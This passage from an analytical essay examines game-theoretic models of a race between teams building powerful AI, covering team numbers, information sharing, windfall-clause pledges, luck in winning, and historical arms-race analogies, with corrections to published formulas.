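- If the second and third teams merge and the combination raises their capability to 0.88, the lead shrinks to 0.02 and the risk rises to 96%.

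A merger between the two front-runners is therefore the best kind for safety, while a merger that creates a strong challenger can be worse than no merger. Armstrong and colleagues did not work this out, but it relies only on their rule for the leader's safety level.

In *AI arms race* (2017), a discussion of the model on the forum LessWrong in which Armstrong took part, one reader drew the more radical conclusion that we should hope for a monopoly rich enough to hire most AI researchers and buy up the smaller groups. The reader argued that larger teams are more capable and so lose less by putting effort into safety, and doubted that non-profit groups could become such a monopoly without the money that commercial groups have.

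In the model, a single team would choose total safety, because it has no rival to outrun and its expected payoff is s. This result depends on payoffs that include only success, a rival's success and disaster. The payoffs leave out what a monopolist might do with a safe and extremely powerful AI, so the result doesn't establish whether a monopoly is desirable overall. It also depends on the assumption that the monopolist judges the danger correctly. Models from 2026 revisit the number of competitors and include firms' decisions to enter the race as part of the game.

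### Information

The paper's best-known result, as Armstrong and colleagues stated it in the 2013 abstract, is that danger increases the more the teams know about each other's capabilities and about their own. They kept this sentence in the 2016 journal version, but the results in the body of the paper are more complicated.

The race is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, because then no team can find out that it is weak or that the race is close.

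The claim fails in some comparisons between private and public information. In the table at the start of this section, two teams with e = 0.5 and µ = 1 face a risk of 56% when each knows only its own capability and 42% when both know everything. At µ = 2, the risks are 19% and 23%, so private information is safer. Armstrong and colleagues note in the body of the paper that public information can be safer when µ and e are both low, but the abstract omits this exception.

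#### Where the order changes

For two teams, it is possible to find the exact point at which public information becomes the more dangerous case. When µ is at least e, the formula for public information simplifies to

e/µ − e²/(3µ²).

When µ is at least K, which is 1 + e for two teams, the risk with private information is

(1 + e)²/(3µ²).

Multiplying both by 3µ² and comparing them shows that public information is more dangerous when 3eµ − e² is greater than (1 + e)², or

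µ > ((1 + e)² + e²)/(3e).

At e = 0.5, this gives (2.25 + 0.25)/1.5, or about 1.67. Emery-Xu and colleagues print the same condition with (1 + e) cubed instead of squared, which would put the change at about µ = 2.42. The cubed version cannot be right for the 2013 model, because public information is already the more dangerous case at µ = 2.

The condition applies up to an enmity of about 0.62. Above that, the change happens while µ is still below K, and the other formula for private information is needed. The results for two teams are:

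| Enmity (e) | Public information is more dangerous when µ is above |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.07 |
| 0.25 | 2.17 |
| 0.5 | 1.67 |
| 0.75 | 1.57 |
| 0.9 | 1.44 |
| 1 | 1 |

The table suggests that at any enmity above 0, public information is riskier than private information if capabilities vary widely enough. Lower enmity only means that they have to vary more. With five teams and e = 0.5, public information becomes riskier at a µ of about 1.94. Even at e = 0.1, two teams with µ = 5 face a slightly higher risk with public information (2.0%) than with private information (1.6%). Emery-Xu and colleagues instead summarise the 2013 result by saying that public information is riskier when enmity is high.

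When e = 1 and µ is at most 1, private and public information are equally dangerous for any number of teams. With public information, the leader's safety level equals its lead, which averages µ/(n + 1). With private information, K = n, so the winner's safety level is its capability divided by n. The winner's capability averages nµ/(n + 1), so its safety level also averages µ/(n + 1), although the safety levels in individual races differ between the two cases.

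Above µ = 1, the risks in the two cases diverge because safety cannot exceed 1. With public information, some leads are now larger than 1, and the excess does not reduce the risk. A lead of 1.5 makes the AI no safer than a lead of 1, so the extra 0.5 does not offset the 50% risk in another race where the lead is only 0.5. With private information, no team reaches the safety limit until µ exceeds n, so the limit has no effect before then.

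#### Why the risks fall at different rates

At high µ, the risk is much lower with private information than with public information. Armstrong and colleagues point out that the risk falls in proportion to 1/µⁿ with private information and 1/µ with public information.

With public information, a race is dangerous only if the second team is within e of the leader. If the range of capabilities, µ, doubles, two teams are about half as likely to be that close. With e = 0.5, the chance is 23% at µ = 4 and 12% at µ = 8. The average risk in these close races is about one half, so the disaster risk is roughly 12% at µ = 4 and 6% at µ = 8.

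With private information, a race is dangerous only if every team is below K. This is why five teams with e = 0.5 and µ = 4 face a risk of only 4% with private information but 27% with public information. Doubling the range halves the chance that any particular team is below K. The chance that all teams are below K therefore falls to a quarter for two teams, from 14% at µ = 4 to 3.5% at µ = 8, and to a thirty-second for five teams. At µ = 8, the five teams face a risk of 0.1% with private information and 14% with public information.

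At low µ these rates do not apply, and the teams' low enmity matters more. With two teams, e = 0.1 and µ = 1, the lead is larger than e in 81% of races, and the laggard gives up in all of those races if it can see the lead. If it can see only its own capability, it would need a capability above 1.1 to be sure of choosing total safety, which no team has.

#### Sharing, secrecy and trust

Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging teams to share what they know about capabilities when µ and e are both low, and to keep it secret when either is higher. They expect outsiders to have rather limited influence over what teams know.

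The most valuable change, from private information to none, seems to be out of reach, because a team that has found out how capable it is cannot forget it. The practical choice is between openness and secrecy, and its effect on the risk varies enormously. Openness lowers the risk from 39% to 10% for two teams with e = 0.1 and µ = 1, but raises it from 4% to 27% for five teams with e = 0.5 and µ = 4. The choice makes little difference near the point where the safer option switches. For two teams with e = 0.5 and µ = 1.5, the risk is 33% with private information and 30% with public information.

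Anyone following this advice needs at least a rough estimate of µ and e, and must believe that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues later found that public information becomes the safer of the two when luck plays a large enough part in the race.

A reader in *AI arms race* raised a different doubt, about whether teams do harm by learning their own capability. A laboratory may invest much more in safety once its leaders believe that their current or near-term work could threaten human existence. This cannot happen in the 2013 model, because every team knows the danger from the start and learns from its capability only how likely it is to win. A real team that discovers how far it has come may also realise for the first time that the danger is close. The reader applied this objection only to what teams know about themselves, so it does not affect the result about knowledge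 of rivals.

Armstrong and colleagues mention in a footnote that secrecy can make it harder for teams to build trust, and so to reach agreements if they need them. We can roughly weigh this drawback against the benefit of secrecy by treating lost trust as a rise in enmity, e, in the model's formulas. For two teams with e = 0.5 and µ = 2, secrecy lowers the risk from 23% to 19%, but this benefit would disappear if secrecy also made the teams more suspicious of each other and raised e to about 0.66. For five teams with e = 0.5 and µ = 4, secrecy lowers the risk from 27% to 4%, and e would have to rise to about 0.88 to cancel the benefit.

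## 2014 to 2021: how the model was received, and a first extension that lowers enmity

The model reached a much larger audience in 2014, when Bostrom included it in *Superintelligence*, his bestselling book about machines far more intelligent than people. It appears in chapter 14, in a box titled "A risk-race to the bottom". Bostrom replaces the formulas with two graphs of the risk, one for two teams and one for five. In an endnote he thanks Armstrong and Shulman for their help.

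The short version omits some exceptions from the 2013 report. Bostrom writes that more competitors mean more risk in every scenario. With private information, this is false once µ is high enough, even at maximum enmity (e = 1). At µ = 10, for example, the risk is then 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five. He also writes that the models are "unequivocal" that information is bad on average. That is true at e = 1, where public information is never safer than private information, but false at lower enmity, where public information is sometimes safer.

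The rest of the chapter adds ideas that the 2013 report lacks. One is that a project may race without an actual rival if it fears being overtaken. Bostrom's example is the atomic bomb, which the Allies would probably have built more slowly if they had not believed, wrongly, that Germany might be close. In the 2013 model's no-information case, with e = 1 and µ = 1, a team that believes it has one rival chooses a safety level of 0.5, so it takes a 50% risk of disaster even if the rival does not exist.

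Bostrom also suggests that teams invest in one another, so that each has a stake in the others' success. He also describes a "windfall clause", under which a firm would share with all of humanity any annual profits above a very high threshold, such as a trillion dollars. He expects such sharing to weaken the race, but he does not include it in the model. Bova and colleagues added it seven years later.

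### Objections from readers

*Superintelligence 28*, a 2015 post for an online reading group on the book, objects that Bostrom's box makes precautions sound purely disadvantageous to a team. If they were, no team would take any, even without rivals. A winner wants precautions because it has to live in the world its AI creates, so a team that has dropped them all would often prefer a smaller chance of winning something worth having. This is consistent with the model's formulas, in which the winner drops every precaution only in the limit where µ is 0.

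In comments included in the same post, Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, thought the model was probably too simple to fit reality and was mainly useful for testing assumptions and inspiring richer models. He doubted that safety and speed conflict, since customers may reward responsible companies, and safety may make AI systems more useful if they work closely with people over long periods. A reader in the 2017 discussion *AI arms race* similarly argued that software that brings in new programs by itself works badly unless its developers find a way to keep out useless and malicious ones.

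In the model's terms, every team would take the precautions that don't slow it down overall, and s would measure only the rest. Total safety would then slow a team down less, which has the same effect as a higher µ. So if Brundage's doubt is correct, the race is safer, but the problem disappears only if no precaution slows a team down. One member of the reading group replied that we should concentrate on the cases where incentives are bad, since we don't need to do anything where they are good. This is a reason to study the model, but it doesn't show that real developers are in the situation it describes.

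Readers had made a related complaint when the report came out in 2013. They said the model includes the money saved by skimping on safety but not the money lost through a reputation for accidents. Others answered that organisations can protect their reputations by hiding accidents, as the Soviet Union at first tried to do after Chernobyl. A more basic limit is that every team's payoff in the model is 0 after a disaster, whatever its reputation, so reputation can restrain a careless team only if carelessness causes smaller, visible accidents first.

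In the 2017 discussion, one reader questioned the phrase "arms race" because each side in an arms race wants to be stronger than the other at every moment, in case there is a fight, while the teams in the model only want to arrive first. Another reader answered that technology companies already benefit from having the best AI at each stage, so they care about their position throughout. The 2013 game leaves out these earlier benefits, because its only prize comes at the end.

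In a longer exchange, one reader thought the payoffs fit nuclear weapons just as well, because the winner rules, the losers live as second-class citizens in a peaceful empire, and everyone dies if someone uses the weapon. A defender of the model, probably Armstrong himself, replied that it was unclear what precautions a bomb project would skimp on, and that coming second in a nuclear race is not so bad. He admitted that the model can fit many problems but suspected that AI fits it more naturally than most. If neither side builds the bomb, both end up about where a close race would have left them and save the expense, whereas if nobody builds AI, everyone misses its benefits. The 2013 payoffs don't cover that last case, so the model can't be used to decide whether the teams should give up the race.

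Another reader imagined a thousand teams, several of which would finish at almost the same time and leave the world divided between different AIs. The finishes would also be close in the model. With no information, every team has the same safety level, so the winner's average lead in score is µ/(n + 1). If µ = 1 and full precautions take a year, the winner of a race with a thousand teams finishes about nine hours before the runner-up on average. A lead that short seems unlikely to decide everything, so the assumption of a single winner is least plausible in crowded races, where the no-information formula gives some of its highest risks.

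A reader also asked Armstrong about adding a government regulator to the model. Armstrong asked for a link to the proposal, and the reader sent one but warned that the ideas were not yet fully developed.

### Does talk of a race encourage one?

By 2021 the model was part of a small field of research. Bova and colleagues mention evolutionary models in which firms learn by imitation, and a model by Naudé and Dimitri that treats the race as a bidding contest but leaves out safety. They also cite Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who in 2019 compared AI with other industries and expected existing competition law would not be enough to stop firms from cutting corners.

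Some researchers worried about the word "race" itself. In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) assessed the risks of the race narrative as well as those of an actual race. The dangers they name include cutting corners on safety and governance, and a higher risk of conflict. They also looked for other ways to describe the development of powerful AI that might encourage collaboration. The paper shared the best paper award at a 2018 conference on AI, ethics and society. ÓhÉigeartaigh already knew the model, since Armstrong and colleagues thank him in the 2013 report for helpful discussions.

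The model gives some support to this worry, because teams act on what they believe about n and e. A team that hears it is racing against many bitter enemies will take fewer precautions, even if the story is false, and its rivals will then have a real reason to fear it. This bears on how people should present the formulas, not on whether they are correct. Bova and colleagues responded by writing "TAI competition" (TAI stands for transformative AI) in most places, though they found "race" unavoidable when discussing the 2013 paper.

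The narrative has since spread well beyond research. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, write that it has taken hold in the United States. They quote a 2024 recommendation to Congress for a Manhattan Project-style programme that would race to build artificial general intelligence. They think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and they urge the United States not to provoke such a race.

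### Pledging the prize

Bova and colleagues looked for a way to lower enmity that teams could write into a contract. They took up the Windfall Clause, a proposal O'Keefe and colleagues published in 2020, in which AI firms promise to donate a large share of any extremely large profits to good causes. The original aim was to spread the benefits of AI fairly. Bova and colleagues argue that the promise would also make the race safer, because teams have less reason to gamble on winning if the winner gives most of the prize away.

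Their version adds two numbers to the 2013 game:

- τ is the share of the prize that the winner donates, from 0 to 1.
- d is how bad it is for a team that the money goes to good causes instead of to the team itself. The scale is the same as for e. At d = 0 a donation is as good as keeping the money, and at d = 1 it is as bad as a disaster.

A team that wins safely keeps 1 − τ of the prize and values the donated part at τ(1 − d). Its payoff is

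(1 − τ) + τ(1 − d) = 1 − τd.

If a rival wins safely, the team values what the rival keeps at (1 − τ)(1 − e), and the donation is again worth τ(1 − d). Its payoff is

(1 − τ)(1 − e) + τ(1 − d) = 1 − τd − (1 − τ)e.

Since only relative distances between utilities matter, we can divide both payoffs by 1 − τd. The team's own success is then worth 1, as in the original game, and a rival's success is worth 1 minus

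e × (1 − τ)/(1 − τd).

This expression is the new enmity. The pledge multiplies the old enmity by (1 − τ)/(1 − τd), and all the 2013 formulas still apply with the new value. If d = 1, the multiplier is 1 and the pledge has no effect, because it reduces the value of success by the same proportion for the winner and the losers.

Suppose two teams with e = 0.5, µ = 2 and public information pledge half the prize to causes with d = 0.2. The pledge multiplies enmity by 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, which lowers it from 0.5 to 0.28 and cuts the disaster risk from 23% to 13%. Success is now worth only 0.9 to the winner, but each team's expected payoff before anyone knows the capabilities rises from 0.58 to 0.67, because the extra safety and the smaller loss from being beaten outweigh the winner's loss from the pledge.

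The next table gives the expected payoff for other pledges in the same race.

| Share pledged (τ) | Payoff if d = 0.2 | Payoff if d = 0.4 | Payoff if d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.578 | 0.578 | 0.578 |
| 0.25 | 0.622 | 0.574 | 0.551 |
| 0.5 | 0.672 | 0.575 | 0.527 |
| 0.75 | 0.731 | 0.582 | 0.508 |
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.600 | 0.500 |

In all three columns, the disaster risk falls as the pledge grows, and it reaches zero when the teams pledge everything. Each team then gets 1 − d whoever wins, which is better than 0.578 if d is below 0.42. Bova and colleagues give this threshold as about 0.4.

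They note that, perhaps surprisingly, the strongest pledge often leaves teams best off. In the column for d = 0.4, for example, pledging a quarter or half of the prize makes the teams slightly worse off than no pledge, while pledging all of it makes them better off. Cautious teams that wanted to start with a small pledge might wrongly conclude that pledging any amount was bad for them.

Bova and colleagues focus on public information and write that the other two cases give the same results except where they say otherwise. With private information, however, an almost complete pledge can reduce risk far less than a complete one. For two teams with e = 0.5, µ = 1 and d = 0.2, pledging 99% of the prize cuts the risk from 42% to under 1% if capabilities are public, but only from 56% to 34% if they are private. In the private case, a complete pledge would eliminate the risk, but at 99% the weakest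 teams still start a chain of safety cuts, even though enmity is very low.

### When teams would sign

With a full pledge, each team is certain of 1 − d. The highest d that teams will accept is therefore 1 minus the payoff they expect without a pledge. Here it is for several races with public information, where the teams decide before they know any capabilities:

| Teams (n) | Enmity (e) | Capability spread (µ) | Risk without a pledge | Highest acceptable d |
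|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 12% | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 23% | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 42% | 0.56 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 42% | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2 | 45% | 0.67 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 67% | 0.93 |

Bova and colleagues found that the incentive to sign grows as the race becomes more dangerous, whether through more teams, higher enmity or a smaller capability spread. In the third and fifth rows, d can even exceed e. Teams would give the whole prize to causes they like less than a rival's victory, because the pledge prevents a disaster that would otherwise be likely.

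Teams value the pledge as insurance against defeat as well as for safety. The third and fourth rows have the same risk, but the teams in the fourth accept a much higher d because, with e = 1, losing is worth nothing to them. This motive remains even if µ is so high that the race is almost perfectly safe. Two teams with e = 0.5 would then expect 0.75 without a pledge, the average of 1 for winning and 0.5 for losing, and would still sign if d were below 0.25.

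Bova and colleagues warn policymakers not to make a race more dangerous to get signatures on an agreement. If negotiations failed or produced only a weak pledge, everyone could end up worse off.

### After capabilities become known

A team that signs early, when nobody knows who is ahead, may regret it later. Bova and colleagues therefore also ask what teams would sign once all capabilities are public. Let s be the leader's safety level without a pledge. The smallest pledge that brings the leader to total safety is (1 − s)/(1 − ds). When s is below 1, the leader gains from this pledge if d is below 1/(1 + s), which is true for any d up to 0.5.

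In the race between A and B, the lead was 0.1 and e was 0.5, so the leader's safety level was 0.2. With d = 0.2, the smallest sufficient pledge is 0.8/0.96, or 83% of the prize. Team A's expected payoff rises from 0.20 to 0.83 and team B's from 0.10 to 0.75, so both have good reason to sign even though they know who is winning.

Bova and colleagues conclude that teams would rarely want to abandon an early pledge, and that a leader would still prefer a strong pledge to none, even if it wanted to weaken its own. Their own conditions do not support this for every race. A leader that has signed a full pledge gets 1 − d, and would get s without it. With two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 2 and d = 0.2, the leader would do better without the pledge whenever its lead is above 0.4, which happens in 64% of races. They reach their more hopeful conclusion by checking whether the leader would accept some pledge,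 but when the leader is already totally safe, that pledge is zero.

The temptation to break the pledge does less damage to safety than it seems. In 56% of races, the leader is at least 0.5 ahead and would choose total safety anyway, so breaking the pledge would take money from the laggard and the good causes but would not raise the risk. In the other 8%, a smaller pledge would suit everyone, which supports the suggestion by Bova and colleagues that teams be able to renegotiate. The temptation almost disappears in very dangerous races, arising in only 4% of races when e = 1 and µ = 1.

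Bostrom had argued in 2014 that collaboration should begin early, while nobody knows which project will win, because a front-runner may be harder to interest in collaborating later. This is true of a leader that is far ahead. But if the race is close, knowing the teams' capabilities can make an agreement easier to reach, since the leader can see how much danger it is in.

### What the pledge depends on

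A team would gain most if all its rivals signed and it did not. To prevent this, Bova and colleagues propose an assurance contract, which takes effect only if every competitor signs. A team that refuses therefore cannot benefit from the others' pledges. But the same rule gives every team a veto. A team whose owners see no value in the chosen causes could block the agreement, and so could a newcomer that enters the race after the others have signed. Neither problem arises in the model, which gives all teams the same d and fixes n in advance.

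The promise may cost little at the start, since teams that consider a windfall unlikely give up very little expected revenue by signing. Bova and colleagues show that the gain from joining does not depend on how likely the windfall is, though they assume that no team can earn one without risking disaster.

The prize also has to be something the winner can divide and give away. Bova and colleagues assume this, and say that the prize could be market share or economic power as well as profit. A military advantage is harder to give away than money. They leave agreements across borders, and with competitors other than firms, to future research. If half of the prize could not be given away, the largest possible pledge would be 0.5. In the table of payoffs above, a pledge of 0.5 is still worthwhile at d = 0.2, but at d = 0.4 the teams would do slightly better with no pledge.

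Doubt about enforcement weakens a pledge in the same way. If everyone expects the winner to pay only half the time, a full pledge affects the teams' choices as much as a pledge of 0.5 that is sure to be paid. Such doubt is reasonable because a winner with an extremely powerful AI might be able to disrupt any legal proceedings against it, as O'Keefe and colleagues had warned. Bova and colleagues answer that teams stand to gain so much from a pledge that they have a strong incentive to find credible ways to commit. That may well be true before the race ends, but a team that has won safely gains τd by keeping the money, and nothing in the model prevents it from doing so.

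## 2022 to 2024: adding luck to the race

In the 2013 model, even the slightest lead wins for certain, which is why evenly matched teams drop almost all precautions. In a preliminary draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) kept the other rules for a two-team race but let the team with the lower score win some of the time. Emery-Xu and colleagues published the finished version in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, online in November 2023 and in print in 2024. It broadens the subject from AI to dangerous military technologies in general, including biological weapons.

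### How luck enters

If g is team A's score minus team B's, team A wins with probability

1/(1 + exp(−mg)).

Here exp(z) means 2.718… raised to the power z, written this way because e already stands for enmity. The decisiveness of the race is m. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss, and as m rises, the higher score becomes more likely to win.

| Decisiveness (m) | Chance of winning with a score 0.1 higher | Chance of winning with a score 0.5 higher |
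|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 52% | 62% |
| 5 | 62% | 92% |
| 10 | 73% | 99% |
| 50 | 99% | almost 100% |
| No luck (m = ∞) | 100% | 100% |

If full precautions take 12 months, a score gap of 0.5 is a lead of six months at the finish. At m = 5, a team with that lead still loses about one race in thirteen.

The formula depends only on m times the gap g, so raising m has the same effect as widening every gap by the same factor. With a gap of just 0.001, the leader wins 73% of races at m = 1,000 and 99.995% at m = 10,000. However small the gap, the leader's chance of winning approaches 100% as m grows, which matches the 2013 rule that the leader always wins. The equilibrium with public information also approaches the 2013 one.

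Emery and colleagues suggest that m would be high for AI if powerful systems came from training known kinds of system with more and more computing power, because a lead in resources would then be hard to overcome. It would be low if researchers still had to find the right approach among many. They also point out that the sudden, random jumps in progress that worry Bostrom may make a race safer, because a team gains less from cutting corners when the outcome depends so much on chance.

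The model assumes that both teams know m, but real teams can only act on their beliefs about it. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore warn that unfounded hype about rapid and certain progress could make a race more dangerous.

### A close race and an uneven one

Take the race between team A (capability 0.6) and team B (0.5) again, with e = 0.5 and public information.

With luck, the test with tiny cuts works even when capabilities are public, because a team's chance of winning no longer jumps. If that chance is P, a cut of ε raises it by εmP(1 − P). Each extra victory is worth the team's own safety level minus (1 − e) times its rival's, and the loss is εP. The gain and the loss are equal when

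m(1 − P) × [own safety − (1 − e) × rival's safety] = 1.

Each team has one such equation. If the left side is still below 1 at total safety, the team stays at total safety. Solving the two equations together with the formula for P gives the first four columns of results below. The last column is for an uneven race in which team B has a capability of 0, so team A leads by 0.6 instead of 0.1.

| Decisiveness (m) | Safety of A | Safety of B | Chance that A wins | Risk, lead of 0.1 | Risk, lead of 0.6 |
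|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 55% | 19% | 4% |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 60% | 58% | 4% |
| 20 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 69% | 75% | 2% |
| 50 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 84% | 83% | 0.1% |
| No luck | 0.20 | 0.10 | 100% | 80% | 0% |

Luck makes the close race much safer. At m = 5, a small cut in safety barely changes a team's chance of winning, so neither team gives up much safety.

Luck makes the uneven race slightly more dangerous. Without luck, team B gives up and team A is completely safe. With luck, team B always has some chance, and because it seldom wins, it loses little by being careless. At m = 10, team B chooses a safety level of 0.61 and wins 11% of the time. Luck lets a careless team that is behind win occasionally, but it also reduces what every team gains by being careless. The second effect is far stronger in close races, where most of the danger was.

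In the close race, the risk at m = 50 is slightly higher than with no luck. This is why Emery-Xu and colleagues prove only that, with public information, risk is higher as m approaches infinity than as it approaches zero. In their simulations, the average risk rises steeply with m at first but falls slightly once m is above about 20.

### No information, and the end of the jumps

When teams know no capabilities, a cut of ε still works like a small upward shift in the range of capabilities, but with luck a team at the top of the range loses some races and a team at the bottom wins some. If W is the difference between their chances of winning when everyone is equally safe, the cut raises a team's chance by εW/µ, and the equilibrium safety level is

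s = µ/(2eW), up to a maximum of 1.

The logistic formula, averaged over the rival's possible capabilities, gives

W = (2/(mµ)) × ln[(1 + exp(mµ))/2] − 1,

where ln is the natural logarithm. W rises from 0 to 1 as m goes from 0 to infinity, so safety falls, and at W = 1 it is back at the 2013 value of µ/(2e). This is the reason for another of the published results: with no information, risk always rises with m unless it is already zero. At µ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, for example, the risk is 20% without luck, 7% at m = 7, and zero once m is below about 4.8.

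Luck also removes the jump that occurs when teams are equally capable. In 2013, any enmity above 0 then led to certain disaster. As µ shrinks to zero, the formula for s becomes

s = 2/(em), again up to 1.

In a decisive race (m = 10), equally matched teams therefore choose total safety as long as enmity, e, is at most 0.2. Above that, the risk rises gradually, reaching 60% at e = 0.5 and 80% at e = 1.

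The other jump, with private information, came from the chain of safety cuts that the weakest teams began. In the earlier example, with µ = 0.5 and e = 0.01, even the weakest possible team wins 14% of races against a fully safe rival when m = 10. If it cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point, but because enmity is so low, this adds only 0.0001 to its expected payoff. The added risk of disaster lowers that payoff by 0.01 × 14%, or 0.0014, so the team stays at total safety, and so does everyone else. The claim that trust helps little among secretive teams therefore depends heavily on the assumption that the best score always wins.

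### Secrecy or openness

The 2013 abstract claimed that knowing more about rivals makes a race more dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe two opposite effects of learning a rival's capability. Teams compete less if they learn they are far apart, but drop precautions to get ahead if they learn they are close. In the table above, at m = 10, the risk is 4% in the first case and 58% in the second. Whether openness helps overall depends on how common the two kinds of race are, and on how teams behave when they can't tell which kind they are in.

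They report three results:

- With private information, as with no information, risk rises with m.
- No information is never riskier than private information.
- Public information is riskier than private information only when the race is decisive enough. At µ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, the order changes at about m = 6.

The 2022 draft also claims that public information is always at least as risky as no information, but it supports this with graphs for six combinations of µ and e, not with a full proof. The journal version makes the formal claim only for private information.

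Emery-Xu and colleagues explain the third result by arguing that when capabilities are public, two close rivals know that a small cut in precautions matters a great deal, so they add precautions quickly once luck makes the cut less valuable. When capabilities are private, they argue, teams respond more slowly. However, the formula they label as the effect of m on a team's chance of winning is actually the effect of the team's score on that chance. If two scores are level, each team wins half the time whatever m is. A lower m instead reduces the reward for a small cut. The point about close rivals still holds after this correction, but the comparison with private information has a bigger problem.

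#### The switching point without luck

Without luck, public information is riskier than private information once µ is high enough. The journal version misstates the condition for this, with a cube in place of a square. The same error appears in the 2022 draft and in a manuscript that Emery-Xu and colleagues dated August 2023, so it did not arise in typesetting. A graph in the August manuscript contradicts the cubed condition, showing private and public information as equally risky at µ = 1.44 and e = 0.9 in the limit without luck. The 2013 formulas give the same result, with a risk of 49% in both cases, whereas the cubed condition would put the switch at µ = 2.84.

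This check also shows that, without luck, private and public information are equally safe at the example's values of µ and e, so even a slight difference in how luck affects them determines which is safer.

#### A problem with the private case

When teams have only private information, stronger teams take more precautions, so the teams' scores are closer together than their capabilities. Luck should therefore affect the outcome more than it would if both teams were equally safe. Emery and colleagues overlook this in their draft's proof. They add luck to the rival's capability and then treat the rival as if it had chosen its precautions based on that total. In the proof, a lucky rival therefore takes extra precautions that offset part of its luck, although a real team chooses its precautions before it knows whether it will be lucky. The journal version gives the same formula for the equilibrium.

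With no luck, this makes no difference. With luck, it makes the private race look more decisive than it is, and therefore more dangerous.

We can instead apply the logistic formula to the actual scores. A team with capability x then compares the gain and loss from a small cut in safety, averaged over all the rivals it might face. The resulting equation has no simple solution, but we can guess a rule s(x), find each team's best response, and repeat until the rule stops changing. The table compares the results, which are accurate to about a percentage point, with the published formula. The public case does not have this problem, and the equations for team A and team B reproduce the draft's figure for m = 4.

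| µ | e | m | Private, published formula | Private, luck added to scores | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.44 | 0.9 | 4 | 36% | 23% | 31% |
| 1.44 | 0.9 | 7 | 45% | 38% | 47% |
| 1.44 | 0.9 | No luck | 49% | 49% | 49% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 30% | 8% | 11% |
| 1 | 0.5 | No luck | 56% | 56% | 42% |

(The draft labels its figures for m = 4 and m = 7 as e = 0.2, but they match e = 0.9, the value used in its graph.)

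Under the published formula, openness is safer at m = 4 and secrecy is safer at m = 7. Once luck affects the scores, secrecy is safer at both values. In the race with µ = 1 and e = 0.5, openness is clearly safer without luck and secrecy is slightly safer with it, a change in the opposite direction from the published result.

This makes sense because luck weakens the chain of safety cuts among weak teams that made secrecy so dangerous at moderate enmity in the model without luck. With public information, teams in a close race still know that it is close.

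These calculations cover only a handful of two-team races, so they don't establish that luck always favours secrecy. But they do mean that this model isn't a good enough reason to rely on the advice to share information about capabilities whenever research is unpredictable. The choice also matters less than it did in the 2013 model. At µ = 1 and e = 0.5, moderate luck reduces the difference between secrecy and openness from 14 percentage points to about 3.

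The other two results seem more robust. In both races in the table, the corrected risk with private information still rises with m, and the no-information case is still the safest. Its risk is zero at m = 4 in the first race and at m = 5 in the second.

### When losers are dangerous too

Emery-Xu and colleagues also let a losing team's carelessness cause harm, by replacing the winner's safety level with a weighted average:

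overall safety = γ × winner's safety + (1 − γ) × loser's safety.

The winner's share, γ, lies between 0.5 and 1, and at γ = 1 only the winner matters, as before. The 2022 draft suggests that γ would be close to 1 if one team suddenly discovered how to build powerful AI and others could copy a safe version. γ would be lower if progress were gradual, since the losing team would then have a powerful system too.

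A lower γ raises the risk for two reasons. The first is that the loser is usually the weaker and less careful team. In the uneven race with m = 10, team A was totally safe and team B had a safety level of 0.61, but the risk was only 4% because team B seldom won. If both teams counted equally and neither changed its behaviour, the risk would be 19%.

The second is that each team has less reason to be careful. When a team wins, part of the benefit of its precautions no longer reaches the outcome, because the loser's safety counts as well. Its precautions now also do some good when it loses, but the team values that less because a rival's success is worth only 1 − e to it. With no information, the equilibrium safety level becomes

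s = µ[1 − e(1 − γ)]/(2eW), up to 1.

In the formula, lowering γ from 1 to 0.5 reduces safety by 50% at e = 1, 25% at e = 0.5, and 5% at e = 0.1. Emery-Xu and colleagues call this a public-good effect and compare it with pollution. They note that states have cut sulphur emissions much more than nitrogen oxide emissions, and attribute this to a state keeping a larger share of the benefit when it cuts its own sulphur than when it cuts its own nitrogen oxides.

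Low enmity offers some protection against careless losers. With µ = 1 and no luck, teams with e = 0.4 stay at total safety even at γ = 0.5. The risk rises from 0% to 25% for teams with e = 0.5, and from 50% to 75% for teams with e = 1. In simulations with public information and µ = 0.72, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that enmity does the most harm when the race is decisive and the loser's safety also counts. The risk can then approach its maximum even when enmity is low.

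The weighted average probably understates the risk. If both teams have a safety level of 0.9, overall safety is 0.9 for any γ, so a second dangerous project adds no danger by itself. If each project could cause a disaster independently, the chance of avoiding disaster would be 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. The average is a better fit when the winner and loser share responsibility for a single danger than when the runner-up builds its own system a year later.

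Emery-Xu and colleagues also let states differ in how bad they consider a disaster. A state that minds disaster less takes fewer precautions, and a more cautious rival responds by cutting its own. They apply this to autocracies and democracies, reasoning that democracies take more care to limit casualties in war. The model doesn't show whether democracies also take more care to avoid accidents with new technology.

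### Four historical cases

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the role of information with four historical cases, sorted by what states knew and how far the laggard was behind a capable leader. The entries give their judgement of how much risk the laggard took.

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Private information | South Africa's nuclear weapons: low | Race for long-range missiles: high |
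| Public information | Space race after Sputnik: high | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: low |

In October 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead and would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959, and the United States quickly built up its own force. When it discovered the mistake in 1961, it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4, and by 1965 it had over 1,000. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the United States, which thought it was weak and could not see the Soviet Union's true position, took risks it might have avoided if the Soviet Union had proved its claims.

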